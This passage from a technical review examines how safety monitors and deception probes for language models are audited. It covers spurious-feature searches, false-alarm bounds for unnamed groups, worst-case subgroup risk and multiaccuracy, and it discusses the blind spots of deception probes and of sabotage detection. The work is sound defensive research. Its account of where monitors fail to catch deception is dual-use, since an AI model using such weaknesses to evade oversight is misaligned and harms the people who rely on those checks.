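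*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* gives better evidence that varied training can work on realistic replies. Its own probe was trained on simple true and false statements, plus questions where the system prompt demanded the wrong answer. That wrong answer had more than 99% of the probability, but the labels still depended on which answer was true. When both replies followed the same persona prompt, this probe scored 0.976 on Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 0.438 for the instruction-pair probe. It also scored at least 0.900 on two Gemma models. None of the personas appeared in its training data, so it hadn't just learned to recognise them.

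The evidence favours the view that truth probes pick up a mixed signal that better training data can clean up, but it doesn't yet support the same conclusion for deception. A probe for factual truth can be expected to flag sarcasm, fiction and the medieval peasant as well, which *Position* counts as false positives. The restyling experiment recovered a signal that survives changes of style, but Kumar thinks this signal is more likely to be a sturdier trace of the prompt than a representation of deception. Separating attempts to mislead from harmless falsehoods would require training data that contains both under similar prompts. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which claims that probes can detect sabotage and deception that a model doesn't put into words, makes a similar comparison in one test. It scores lies against honest replies from the same experimental condition, so the condition alone can't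 distinguish them.

Varied training also removes only the cues that researchers thought to vary. The probe that reads the answer to "Did you lie?" had a nearly perfect AUROC on Gemma 4 in three tests of whether a probe tracks likelihood, a persona's beliefs or obedience instead of truth. When true and false replies followed the same persona prompt, its AUROC was 0.171. Some other feature was reversing its scores, but the researchers could not identify it.

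## Searching for interfering features that nobody has named

A developer has to think of pirate speech before testing whether it confuses a deception probe. An automated search can suggest features to test. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) describes a search for text classifiers that also checks whether the classifier uses the patterns the search finds.

### From guesses to executable tests

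Ravuru and Srivastava give GPT-4o 5,000 training examples, 40 at a time and without their labels. For each batch, the model proposes up to five surface patterns that recur in the texts but shouldn't matter for the task. It describes each pattern in words and as a line of Python that returns true or false for any text, so every later step can check the whole data set for the pattern unambiguously.

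They first tried this on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for which the classifier has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, and merging those with near-identical descriptions left 395. Another model, Qwen3-32B, then checked whether the code matched the descriptions, and GPT-4o rewrote the faulty lines, which left 301 working patterns. Merging similar patterns that were true of mostly the same texts left 172.

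Next comes a statistical filter. For each pattern and label, the search counts how often they occur together and apart. Fisher's exact test then gives the probability of an association at least that strong if the two were unrelated. With 172 patterns and three labels there are 516 tests, so about 26 would pass at the 5% level by chance. The search therefore uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and accepts those up to the largest k for which

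p₍ₖ₎ ≤ 0.05 · k/m

This keeps the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted patterns to about 5%. The odds of the label must also be at least 1.5 times as high when a pattern is present as when it is absent (an odds ratio of at least 1.5), and the pattern must pass again on held-out data. The search then ranks the remaining patterns and keeps ten.

A pattern can be associated with a label in the data without the classifier using it. Suppose negation is associated with contradiction. The test is to compare pairs that are not contradictions, with and without a negation. If the classifier mislabels them as contradictions more often when they contain a negation, it may be relying on the negation, and the pattern goes on to the last step.

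That step is a matched edit, in which GPT-4o rewrites the text to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The line of code checks that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B must assign the correct label without being shown that label. The search counts a pattern as confirmed if the edits lower the classifier's probability for the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average, with p < 0.01. A person reviewed 100 accepted edits and found that 94 had kept their label and 98 had lost the pattern.

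### Patterns the search confirmed

The edits confirmed nine of the ten patterns on BERT, a small language model from 2018, and six on its successor RoBERTa. These five show the range:

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Average shift (points) | Edited pairs | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Implies | 3.49 | −15.0 | 106 | Yes | Yes |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neither | 3.26 | −11.1 | 93 | Yes | Yes |
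| Negation in the second sentence | Contradicts | 2.86 | −7.9 | 421 | Yes | Yes |
| "And" or "but" in the first, "never" or "always" in the second | Contradicts | 3.35 | −6.7 | 75 | Yes | No |
| "Always" or "every" in the first, "never" or "no" in the second | Contradicts | 10.01 | −7.4 | 27 | No | No |

A strong association in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it, but the last row, which Ravuru and Srivastava cite as evidence for this, is poor evidence. The pattern failed the test even though its average shift was larger than for two of the patterns confirmed on BERT. The test used only 27 edited pairs, and they calculate that a test that small would detect such an effect about one time in three.

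On film reviews, the search did not confirm any shortcuts. Its final patterns were all lists of opinion words, such as "superb" or "worst". Five on one data set and eight on another had enough examples to test, and removing them moved BERT's scores by less than one point on average. Ravuru and Srivastava count this as a success, since a sentiment classifier should respond to opinion words. The result shows that a strong association isn't enough for a pattern to pass the last step. It doesn't rule out shortcuts in the classifiers, because no other kind of pattern reached the final ten.

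Toxicity classification is closer to what a safety monitor does. On CivilComments, a large set of public comments, the search confirmed ten patterns on both models. Six contained words for religious, racial or sexual identities. The largest shift, 67 points on BERT, came from insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", but this response is probably not spurious, because insults are part of what makes a comment toxic. The reviewer found that 49 of the 50 toxicity edits left the label unchanged, but a comment can become less toxic and still be toxic, as with Klein's negation edits. The search shows that a classifier depends on a pattern, but a person still has to decide whether the classifier should depend on it.

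Ravuru and Srivastava then used the patterns to repair the classifier. They sorted the comments into groups by pattern and retrained the classifier's last layer on equal numbers from each group. Accuracy on the worst of 16 combinations of identity and label rose from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa. An earlier study had reached 70.1% with groups that people had labelled by hand, so the search replaced the demographic labels with no apparent loss of accuracy.

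A search that ranked single words, much like the trigger-word ranking for prompt-injection detectors, found only insults and reached 64.8% with BERT. But the single-word search did better with a different retraining method, at 69.3% against 66.0%.

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the statistical half of the search on RewardBench 2, which pairs preferred replies with rejected ones. In its safety portion, the odds that a reply was preferred were 25.5 times as high if it contained an apology. A judge trained on such data could learn to reward apologies, and Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that judges do reward them. But the RewardBench 2 result is only an association in the data, because this half of the search doesn't involve a classifier.

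The main limitation is that a pattern has to fit in a line of code. Topic, tone and persona, which are among the features that misled the deception probes, would be hard to express this way, unlike benchmark formatting with its four lettered options. By default, the search also discards any pattern found in more than 90% of the examples with a given label, because such a pattern is probably part of the label's definition. If every deceptive example in a training set came from the same template, this filter would discard the cue that the developer needs to know about.

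### Learning from false alarms

A monitor's errors can reveal a spurious response before anyone can describe it. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) applied this idea to probes that read the activations of ResNet50, an image classifier. They trained a standard probe for each of 148 objects, such as a horse or a car, using 50 images with the object and 50 without. They then ran the horse probe on more images without horses and collected 50 that it wrongly flagged. They trained a second probe to separate these false alarms from ordinary images without horses.

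The second probe was trained on data with no horses, yet it detected horses nearly as well as the first. Across the 148 objects, these deliberately wrong probes were 74% accurate on average, compared with 81% for the standard probes and 50% for guessing. The two kinds of probe also had similar weights, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62. For comparison, the probes for sinks and toilets, which often appear in the same rooms, had a similarity of 0.44.

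Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of a standard probe's accuracy comes from spurious correlations. Their visualisations support this, showing that the car probe responded to roads and vegetation. The similarity between the two probes' weights is weaker evidence, because the first probe selected the second one's training images. With only 100 training images, some of the first probe's weights are likely to be random noise. The images it wrongly flagged would tend to score high on that noise, so the second probe would learn the noise too, even if the images shared no meaningful feature.

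The method would suit safety monitors because nearly all their alarms on live traffic are false, which gives a developer plenty of examples. The second probe gives a direction in the activations, and reading the texts that score highest along it might suggest a name for the feature. The method can't reveal a feature that lowers the monitor's score, because harmful requests that the monitor misses don't produce false alarms.

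### Writing counterexamples to a guess

Researchers can also use a language model to generate hypotheses about what a detector responds to and write texts that test them. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026), Ma, Liang and colleagues applied this method to features from sparse autoencoders, which re-express a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features are more active on step-by-step reasoning than on ordinary web text, and earlier studies had taken them to represent reasoning.

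The researchers selected the 100 features with the largest difference for each combination of model, layer and data set. They first inserted a few of each feature's most activating words into ordinary text. This alone activated 45 to 90% of the features. In the main results, the range was 23 to 66% when counting only large effects.

For the features that didn't respond, Gemini 3 Pro received the most activating words and some sample texts, and proposed an explanation, for example that the feature detects openings such as "Let's break down". It then wrote texts that fitted the pattern but contained no reasoning, and paraphrased real reasoning to avoid the pattern. A text without reasoning counted as a false positive if its activation exceeded half the maximum on the original reasoning samples. A paraphrase counted as a miss if its activation stayed below a twentieth of that maximum. The model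 had up to ten rounds to produce three of each. None of the 248 features tested this way qualified as a genuine reasoning feature.

The same procedure would work with a monitor's score in place of the feature's activation. It needs no access to the monitor's internals, and it can explore tone and phrasing that are hard to express in code. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) applies a similar loop to image classifiers, using an agent that proposes hypotheses, runs experiments and revises them.

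A determined search could probably find three exceptions to almost any detector. The counterexamples from Ma and colleagues show that the features respond to more than reasoning, but they don't show how often the features would go wrong on ordinary text. A developer who finds a weakness this way still has to measure how common such inputs are in actual use.

### Comparing the target with a rival outcome

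Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, proposes a test that needs labels but no edits. It checks whether a score predicts its intended outcome better than a rival outcome it isn't supposed to predict, such as race for a law school admissions score. Someone has to name the rival first, so the test can screen candidates but can't find them.

The first step is to fit two curves on a held-out part of the data, one that turns the score into a probability of the intended outcome and one that turns it into a probability of the rival. On new cases, each forecast then receives a loss, such as −log p, where p is the probability it gave to what actually happened. For each case i, the test takes the difference

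Δᵢ = loss for the rival − loss for the intended outcome

and uses a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether the differences tend to be positive. If they do, the score passes. A failure is inconclusive, because the data may simply be too few.

In Coston's example, a model predicts first-year law school grades from test scores and college grades. This version of the test compares three measures of academic success with one rival outcome. The model passed when the rival was gender but failed when it was race, which had the lowest loss of the four outcomes for 91% of applicants.

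That figure is less damning than it looks, because 93% of the people in the data were white. Forecasting a 93% chance of being white for everyone gives a log loss of 0.07 for each white applicant. A 50% forecast of above-median grades gives everyone a loss of 0.69. Race would therefore beat first-year grades for most applicants even if the score contained no information about race. In general, a perfectly calibrated forecast has an average log loss of

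H(Y) − I(Y; S)

where H(Y) is the entropy of the outcome Y, which depends only on how common it is, and I(Y; S) is the information that the score S gives about it. Coston fits the curves separately to remove the effect of different base rates, but this leaves H(Y) in the comparison.

Another result in the paper suggests that this matters. A version of the model trained to hide race still failed, with a p-value near 1, even though its correlation with race had fallen from 0.39 to 0.10. The original model does seem to track race, since its AUROC was 0.89 for race and 0.63 to 0.76 for the measures of success.

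For a safety monitor, base rates could cause the opposite error. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a forecast of harm has a tiny average loss whatever the monitor does, so the monitor would pass the test against nearly any common rival. A developer could avoid this by sampling test cases so that the target and the rival are equally common.

Even then, the test is lenient, because passing shows only that the cue matters less than the target. In the two-feature model, the label and the cue are equally common, so the score predicts the label better than it predicts the cue whenever the cue's weight is below 1. At ρ = 0.9, the monitor that uses the cue has an AUROC of 0.96 for the label and 0.93 for the cue. Given enough data, it would pass, even though it flags 36% of the benign inputs that carry the cue.

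Screening many rival features also makes a statistically significant result harder to reach. Coston tested the COMPAS score, which rates how likely defendants are to reoffend, against both age and race. Correcting for two tests lowered the first threshold from 0.05 to 0.025. The p-value for race was 0.0255, so the result was inconclusive.

### What a search can prove

Let S(f) be the size of a monitor's cross-sensitivity to feature f, and let S_max be its largest value over all features that might occur in use. If a search finds a feature with S(f) = 0.4, then S_max is at least 0.4. Each confirmed feature therefore gives a lower bound on the worst cross-sensitivity, and further searching can raise this bound but cannot lower it.

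The bound holds only if the developer takes two precautions. The largest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high, so the developer should measure the winning feature again on new texts. To bound the effect of a single feature, the developer also has to edit that feature alone. Ravuru and Srivastava usually removed all the patterns detected in a text at once, so the drop in the score bounds their combined effect and may overstate the effect of each one. When they removed one pattern at a time from the toxic comments, the effect of interjections on BERT was no longer significant.

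Even a long list of confirmed features can miss the worst one. For example, researchers have spent years studying biases in reward models, which score replies during the training of language models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models and found that known biases towards length, flattery and overconfidence persisted. It also found new ones, including a preference for the style of particular models. *RewardExplainer* (2026) identified six candidate biases in one reward model from just 50 pairs of replies.

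A search that finds nothing does not give an upper bound on its own. Ravuru and Srivastava tested 95 candidate patterns on one part of RewardBench 2 and found none that was significant. They point out that this could mean either that there was no surface signal or that their patterns couldn't express it.

To learn something from an empty search, a developer has to know its detection rate d, the probability that it would find a feature of a given strength if the monitor responded to one. Suppose the developer thinks beforehand that there is an even chance of such a feature. After an empty search, the probability is

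(1 − d)/(2 − d)

With a detection rate of 90%, the probability falls from 50% to 9%. With a rate of 50% it falls to 33%, and with a rate near zero it hardly changes.

### Estimating the detection rate

Researchers can estimate d by running the search on a classifier whose biases they already know. On MNLI, Ravuru and Srivastava recovered all three well-known kinds of shortcut (word overlap, negation and length). On CivilComments, they recovered six of the eight labeled identities, missing "male" and "female".

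Six out of eight is a rate of 75%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from 35 to 97%. Over that range, the calculation above gives a 3 to 39% probability of a hidden feature after an empty search. The true rate is probably lower for unknown features than for known ones, because the shortcuts in MNLI appear in many published papers that may be in GPT-4o's training data, and identity terms are easy to write as lists of words.

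Repeating the search with another model doesn't solve this. When Ravuru and Srivastava replaced GPT-4o with the open model gpt-oss-120b on MNLI, the new model's candidates included nine of the original ten patterns. This shows that the search is repeatable, but two language models trained on similar text may still overlook the same things.

A better check is to plant a response that nobody could have read about. A developer could pick an arbitrary feature, such as semicolons, resample the training data so that the feature agrees with the label 90% of the time, and retrain the monitor. The developer would then add or remove only that feature in a set of texts to confirm that the monitor had learned to respond to it. Without this step, the search might find nothing because there was no response to find. Someone who doesn't know which feature was planted would then run the search. Repeating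 this with many features of different kinds and strengths would give a detection rate for each kind. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate for one kind is at least 90% would take 29 planted features of that kind, even if the search found all of them.

Researchers already do something similar with image classifiers. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) checks its search on three standard data sets with known spurious features, including Colored MNIST, whose handwritten digits are coloured so that colour predicts the label. Klein's resampled training data in effect planted a response to first-person words in activation probes, but nobody then tested whether a search would find it.

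None of these studies measures how often a search finds features planted in a safety monitor. The six identities recovered from the toxicity classifier are the nearest equivalent. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) constructs two artificial campaigns to test a monitoring method for safety classifiers, but it doesn't search for unnamed features. A planted test would be limited by what people choose to plant. A search that finds most planted semicolons and stock phrases might still miss personas, so the developer would need to plant those as well.

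## What an average error rate implies for groups nobody has named

A search gives only a lower bound on a monitor's worst cross-sensitivity, so an upper bound has to come from elsewhere. The easiest place to look is the overall false-positive rate. If a monitor rarely flags benign inputs, it can't often flag the ones with a feature that many of them share, even if nobody has thought of that feature. This limits the false alarms a feature can cause but not cross-sensitivity itself, because a feature can raise the score a long way without pushing it past the threshold.

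### What a clean test certifies

Suppose a monitor flags none of n benign test inputs. If its true FPR is q, the probability of this is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% and solving for q gives the 95% upper limit:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) derives the limit for detectors of AI-written text, but the formula applies to any yes-or-no alarm.

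| Benign tests, no alarms | 95% upper limit on FPR |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A developer with 300 clean tests can therefore claim an FPR of about 1% or less. But if only 20 of the 300 inputs happen to contain a rare feature, the limit for inputs with that feature is 14%. A developer who knows about the feature can write 280 more examples of it, but if nobody has named the feature, the developer has only the original 20.

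A test with no false alarms is also weak evidence at the very low rates developers aim for. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows this for tests that look for harmful replies, and the same arithmetic applies to false alarms. Suppose the true rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.05%. If 520 trials produce no false alarms, the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50% to 44%, while one false alarm raises it to 61%. If the two possible rates are 1% and 0.5% instead, 520 trials with no false alarms lower the probability of the higher rate to 7%.

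These calculations assume that trials are independent and resemble real traffic, but the trials in a test set are often not independent. If a developer writes 20 prompts and has a language model paraphrase each one 15 times, the test set has 300 inputs. But if the monitor treats all the paraphrases of a prompt alike, the test has only 20 independent trials, and the limit is 14% again.

The developer also has to fix the number of trials beforehand. A monitor with an FPR of 1% raises no alarms on a batch of 300 benign inputs about 5% of the time. Someone who runs 20 such batches has a 63% chance of seeing at least one with no alarms, and reporting only that one would be misleading.

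### The margin on a calibrated threshold

On the calibration set, the FPR equals the target by construction. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, give a bound on how much higher the true rate can be. Their own detector learns what benign activations look like and flags unusual ones, but the bound works for any score. The developer takes m independent benign inputs that played no part in training and sets the threshold so that at most a share q of them score above it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true FPR is then at most

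q + √(log(2/δ) / (2m))

With m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is √(ln 40 / 20,000) ≈ 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points, so a target of 1% comes with a guarantee of about 2.4%. The margin doesn't shrink with the target, so a target of 0.1% comes with a guarantee of only about 1.5%. Reducing the margin to 0.1 percentage points would take about 1.8 million calibration inputs.

This is more pessimistic than necessary, partly because the guarantee covers every possible threshold. If a developer instead fixes the threshold and then counts 100 alarms on 10,000 new benign inputs, the exact binomial upper limit on the false alarm rate is about 1.2%. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) reports a similar gap in a simulation with a true error rate of 10% and 200 samples. A bound with the same square-root form averaged 18.7%, compared with 14.3% for the exact limit.

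Neither limit covers missed detections or benign inputs of a different kind from those in the calibration set. Before recalibration, Chen and colleagues' detector had false-positive rates between 12% and 92%, depending on the model, on two kinds of benign text that were absent from training.

### A bound that needs no feature names

Let G be any group of benign inputs, and let α be its share of all benign traffic. The overall FPR is a weighted average of the rate in the group and the rate in the rest:

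FPR = α · FPR_G + (1 − α) · FPR_rest

The last term can't be negative, so α · FPR_G is at most FPR, and therefore

FPR_G ≤ FPR / α

A monitor that flags 1% of benign traffic overall can flag at most 20% of any group that makes up 5% of that traffic. The group might be everyone who writes in a certain dialect, or it might share a trait that nobody could put into words. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) uses the same argument for statistical predictions about subgroups of patients.

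When a test produces no false positives, the FPR limit for an unnamed group can be only slightly higher than the limit for a named group of the same size. The 20 inputs with the rare feature were one fifteenth of the 300 tests, and they limited that group's FPR to 13.9%. All 300 tests together limit the overall FPR to 0.99%, so any group that makes up one fifteenth of benign traffic has an FPR of at most 15 times that, or 14.9%. This limit holds for all such groups at once. Naming a group is useful mainly because it lets the developer collect more examples of it.

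The bound is much less useful for small groups:

| Group's share of benign traffic | Limit if overall FPR is 1% | Limit if overall FPR is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 5% | 20% | 2% |
| 1% | 100% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 100% |

Even a monitor with a false positive rate of 0.1%, the rate at which Anthropic calibrated several of its classifiers, could flag every benign request from a group that sends one in a thousand benign requests. In a service with a million benign requests a day, that would be a thousand requests a day.

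The overall FPR can also rise because a group grows, even if the monitor doesn't change. Suppose all the false alarms fall on the 5% group, so the monitor flags 20% of that group's inputs and no other benign inputs. If the group grows to half of benign traffic, perhaps because a large customer starts using the model for one kind of work, the overall FPR rises from 1% to 10%.

Some evidence suggests that a guarantee on average risk can fail in practice when the mix of groups changes. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) studied a method that guarantees the average risk for models that either answer a multiple-choice question or abstain. After a mild shift in the mix, the risk exceeded its budget in up to 47% of trials. Their remedy enforces the guarantee in every group of a hierarchy, but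 a user has to define the hierarchy first.

### Why the bound can't be tighter for every group

If any set of inputs counts as a group, no bound tighter than FPR/α is possible. For any monitor with an overall FPR of 1%, we can combine all the benign inputs it flags with enough unflagged benign ones to form a group that makes up 5% of benign traffic. This group has an FPR of exactly 20%.

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) raises the same problem for fairness. Any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group of people it misclassified, so it is unreasonable to demand equal error rates for every conceivable group.

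Barber and colleagues prove a related result for prediction intervals, such as a range for how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. Suppose a method guarantees, without assumptions about the data, that its ranges will be right 95% of the time in every group that makes up at least a tenth of patients. Its ranges must then be essentially as wide as those of a method that is right 99.5% of the time overall. This matches the FPR/α bound, since an error rate of 0.5% divided by a tenth is 5%.

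Developers worry about false alarms that share a feature, which might recur in new traffic, more than about a random collection of them. A developer can get a tighter bound by considering only the groups that some set of attributes, or some type of rule, can pick out. The bound then covers an unknown feature only if those attributes or rules can pick it out.

### The worst group within chosen attributes

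*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) considers groups that differ from the rest of benign traffic only in their mix of attributes Z. The developer chooses these attributes, which might include the topic, language and length of each input. Let μ(Z) be the FPR among benign inputs with the same values of Z. The worst-case risk W_α is the highest average of μ(Z) over any such group that makes up at least a share α of benign traffic.

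Suppose that Z sorts benign inputs into three kinds:

| Kind of input | Share of benign traffic | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 9% |
| B | 7% | 4% |
| C | 90% | 0.5% |

The overall FPR is 1%. The worst group with a 5% share of benign traffic contains all of kind A, which has a 3% share and a 9% FPR, plus a 2% share from kind B, which has a 4% FPR. The group's FPR is therefore (3 × 9% + 2 × 4%)/5 = 7%, far below the 20% that the overall rate alone allows. If this group grew to half of benign traffic, the overall FPR would rise to about 3.8%, compared with 10% if the group's FPR were 20%.

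With many attributes, nobody can list the kinds by hand, but a formula gives the same answer:

W_α = min over η of { η + (1/α) · E[(μ(Z) − η)₊] }

Here E is the average over benign traffic, and (x)₊ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The best η is the cut-off above which the worst share α begins, which is 4% in the example. Only kind A exceeds it, by 5 percentage points on 3% of the traffic, so the average excess over all benign traffic is 0.15 percentage points. Dividing by α = 0.05 gives 3 percentage points, and adding η gives 7%. In finance, this quantity is called conditional value-at-risk, the average loss in the worst cases.

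A developer can also use the formula to find the smallest group size for which W_α stays below the highest acceptable FPR. In the example, a 5% limit gives a size of about 11%, so every group defined by Z that makes up at least that share of benign traffic is within the limit. The overall rate alone would guarantee this only for groups of 20% or more.

### Estimating the worst case

The developer can't observe μ(Z), only whether the monitor raised an alarm on each benign input. Li, Namkoong and Xia therefore split the data. On one part, they train a model to predict the error from Z. On the other, they find the share α of inputs with the highest predicted error and average the predictions in that share. To correct for the model's mistakes, they add the average difference between the actual and predicted errors in the same share. They then swap the parts, repeat the procedure and average the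 results.

The correction adds the difference between the actual and predicted rates to the predicted rate, which gives the actual rate. For a monitor, the estimate is therefore roughly the observed FPR among the inputs that the model predicted would be worst. This makes it less vulnerable to a model that overestimates their FPR. But if the model fails to find the worst group, the estimate will be the FPR of a better group and will be too low. The paper's error bounds include a term for how far the best available model is from the true μ(Z), and a developer usually can't measure that distance.

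Estimating error rates for small groups also takes more data, because only a share α of the inputs bears directly on the answer. With 10,000 benign inputs and α = 5%, the worst group has 500 inputs, and an estimated error rate of 7% has a margin of error of about two percentage points. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) shows that, for a given precision, the number of inputs required grows in proportion to 1/α in the worst case, whatever the method of estimation.

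The method has had some success outside AI safety. Li, Namkoong and Xia compared four models that classify land use in satellite images. On images from before 2014, the models had nearly the same accuracy, about 60%. One of them, based on the image-and-text model CLIP, had a clearly lower worst-case loss over attributes such as region, year and cloud cover. On images from 2016 to 2018 its accuracy was 56%, compared with 51 to 53% for the others, and on images from Africa it was 38%, compared with 31 to 33%. Choosing by average loss on the older images would have picked the model with the lowest overall accuracy on the newer ones. This is a single comparison of four models, and researchers already knew that CLIP models performed well on new kinds of images.

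The method also showed that, for models that predict the right dose of the blood thinner warfarin, the loss in the worst 5% of patients was up to six times the average.

### Features that the attributes miss

In this approach, an unknown feature can be any combination of the attributes in Z, so nobody has to guess that, say, long Portuguese prompts about medicine are the problem. But Z has to contain length, language and topic, or something that reveals them.

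W_α may not reflect the effect of a feature outside Z at all. Suppose Z records only the topic, and 5% of the benign inputs on every topic involve role-play. The monitor flags 20% of these role-play inputs and none of the other benign inputs. The FPR is then 1% on every topic, so W_α is 1% for every group size, even though the FPR on role-play inputs is 20%. More data wouldn't help, because μ(Z) averages over everything that Z leaves out.

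One response is to add more to Z, which could include an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes to represent a text. Li, Namkoong and Xia did something similar with verbal descriptions of the land-use categories. An embedding would probably reflect role-play, along with many features nobody has listed.

A richer Z can't lower W_α, though, and usually raises it. If Z is the whole input and the monitor always gives the same input the same score, μ(Z) is always 0 or 1, and W_α goes back to FPR/α. Predicting errors is also harder when Z is richer. A developer has to choose between a tight limit on a few kinds of feature and a loose limit on many.

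### Checking every combination of listed attributes

Testing attributes one at a time can miss a problem that appears only when they are combined. Suppose half of benign prompts involve fiction and half involve chemistry, independently of each other. A monitor flags 2% of the prompts that have exactly one of these features and no others. Its false positive rate is 1% with fiction and 1% without it, and the same is true of chemistry. Neither feature seems to matter, yet chemistry prompts without fiction are flagged at twice the average rate. Kearns and colleagues call the equivalent problem in fairness "gerrymandering", and give the example of a classifier that accepts only black men and white women.

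They propose auditing a whole class of groups, such as every combination of listed attributes or every group that a weighted sum of attributes can pick out. A classifier passes if every group in the class satisfies

(group's share) × |FPR_G − FPR| ≤ γ

where γ is a tolerance and the share counts only benign members. Multiplying by the share allows larger deviations in smaller groups, since nobody can measure the rate of a tiny group precisely.

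For a safety monitor, γ has to be much smaller than the overall FPR. Because share × FPR_G can never exceed the overall FPR, a monitor with an overall FPR of 1% always passes the test at γ = 0.01. At γ = 0.001, the same monitor passes only if every group with a 5% share has an FPR of at most 3% and every group with a 1% share has an FPR of at most 11%.

The amount of data needed to check many groups at once grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. Suppose a developer wants to estimate, to within 0.1 percentage points, the share of benign inputs that both belong to a group and set off the alarm. The standard bound for one group requires about 1.8 million inputs. Twenty yes-or-no attributes define about a million groups if each group consists of the inputs that have all the attributes in a particular selection. Estimating the share for all of these groups at once takes about 8.8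 million inputs. For infinite classes of groups, such as those defined by weighted sums, Kearns and colleagues replace the logarithm with the VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can divide up in every possible way.

The computation is the harder part. A computer can check a million groups, but a hundred attributes define about 10³⁰. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding a violation is equivalent to a known problem in learning theory, that of finding a rule that predicts labels at least slightly better than chance whenever some rule in a given class predicts them well. If the monitor flags one group unusually often, membership of that group helps predict alarms. Conversely, if a rule predicts alarms, either the inputs it selects or the ones it leaves out have an unusual alarm rate. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no fast algorithm can solve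 this problem on every data set, even for simple combinations of attributes.

This is a worst-case result, and the equivalence also suggests a practical audit, in which a developer trains an ordinary classifier to predict from the attributes of benign inputs which ones set off the alarm. The formal equivalence assumes that the monitor flags half of the benign inputs. If it flags only 1%, the auditing classifier could be 99% accurate by never predicting an alarm, so the developer would have to give the flagged inputs more weight in training. Kearns and colleagues used fast regression methods on a crime data set with 18 protected attributes to find unequal false-positive rates across groups and to train classifiers that made those rates roughly equal.

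Like the searches for single features, such an audit can confirm a violation but can't rule one out. The guarantee for the whole class holds only if the search was exhaustive.

An unknown feature here means an unforeseen combination of known attributes. The auditor might discover that factual chemistry questions are a problem, but only if someone has recorded which prompts involve fiction and which involve chemistry. The patterns UNMASK proposes could serve as these attributes. Training methods that reduce the error of the worst listed group have the same limitation, and *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) shows that they can increase the error of an unlisted group.

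### Learning the structure of the errors

Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, do without a list of attributes. Their auditor is a learning algorithm that receives some representation of each input and tries to predict the classifier's errors. Let f(x) be the classifier's score for input x, between 0 and 1, and let y(x) be the correct label, 0 or 1. The residual f(x) − y(x) is positive when the score is too high and negative when it is too low. If the auditor learns a function h for which

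E[h(x) · (f(x) − y(x))] > ε

the errors have a pattern, and h describes it. If the average stays at or below a small tolerance ε, the classifier passes. A classifier is *multiaccurate* for a class of functions if no function in the class finds a pattern larger than ε.

On benign inputs the correct label is 0, so the residual is the monitor's score. The auditor can therefore find a feature that raises the score even if it doesn't yet set off the alarm, which a count of false positives would miss. This is useful to a developer worried about cross-sensitivity, provided the monitor's scores are meant as probabilities.

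Passing the audit limits the error rate in a group, but only if the auditor can recognise the group. For benign inputs and a threshold of 0.5, the result that Kim and colleagues prove becomes

FPR_G ≤ 2(ε + τ)/α

where τ is the share of benign inputs for which the closest function in the class gets membership of the group wrong. With ε = 0.001 and a group with a 5% share, perfect recognition gives a limit of 4%. If the function gets membership wrong for 1% of inputs, the limit is 44%, which is worse than the 20% that an overall FPR of 1% gives with no audit at all. A mistake on 1% of inputs sounds small, but it is a fifth of the size of the group.

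An auditor may still be useful in cases where the formula guarantees little. Kim and colleagues trained a network to classify faces as male or female, using a well-known collection of celebrity photographs. They then audited it on 855 photographs from a more balanced collection, without telling the auditor anyone's skin colour. When the auditor found a pattern, they adjusted the scores to reduce it and ran the audit again, stopping after five rounds. These are the error rates on 415 other photographs:

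| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 9.9% | 3.9% |
| Dark-skinned women | 39.8% | 12.5% |
| Light-skinned women | 5.2% | 1.0% |
| Dark-skinned men | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| Light-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% |

The auditor found the group with the highest error rate without a label for it. The test set included only about 90 dark-skinned women, but the improvement is large even for a sample that small. The correction worked less well for men. On another collection, where the audit data resembled the training data, the error rate for women fell from 23.1% to 11.3%, but the rate for men rose from 0.7% to 3.2%.

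An unknown feature can now be anything the auditor can learn from the available data, using its representation of the input. This set is broader than a list of attributes but harder to specify in advance. Kim and colleagues point out that covering every possible function would require learning the correct label for every input, which is impossible from a small sample.

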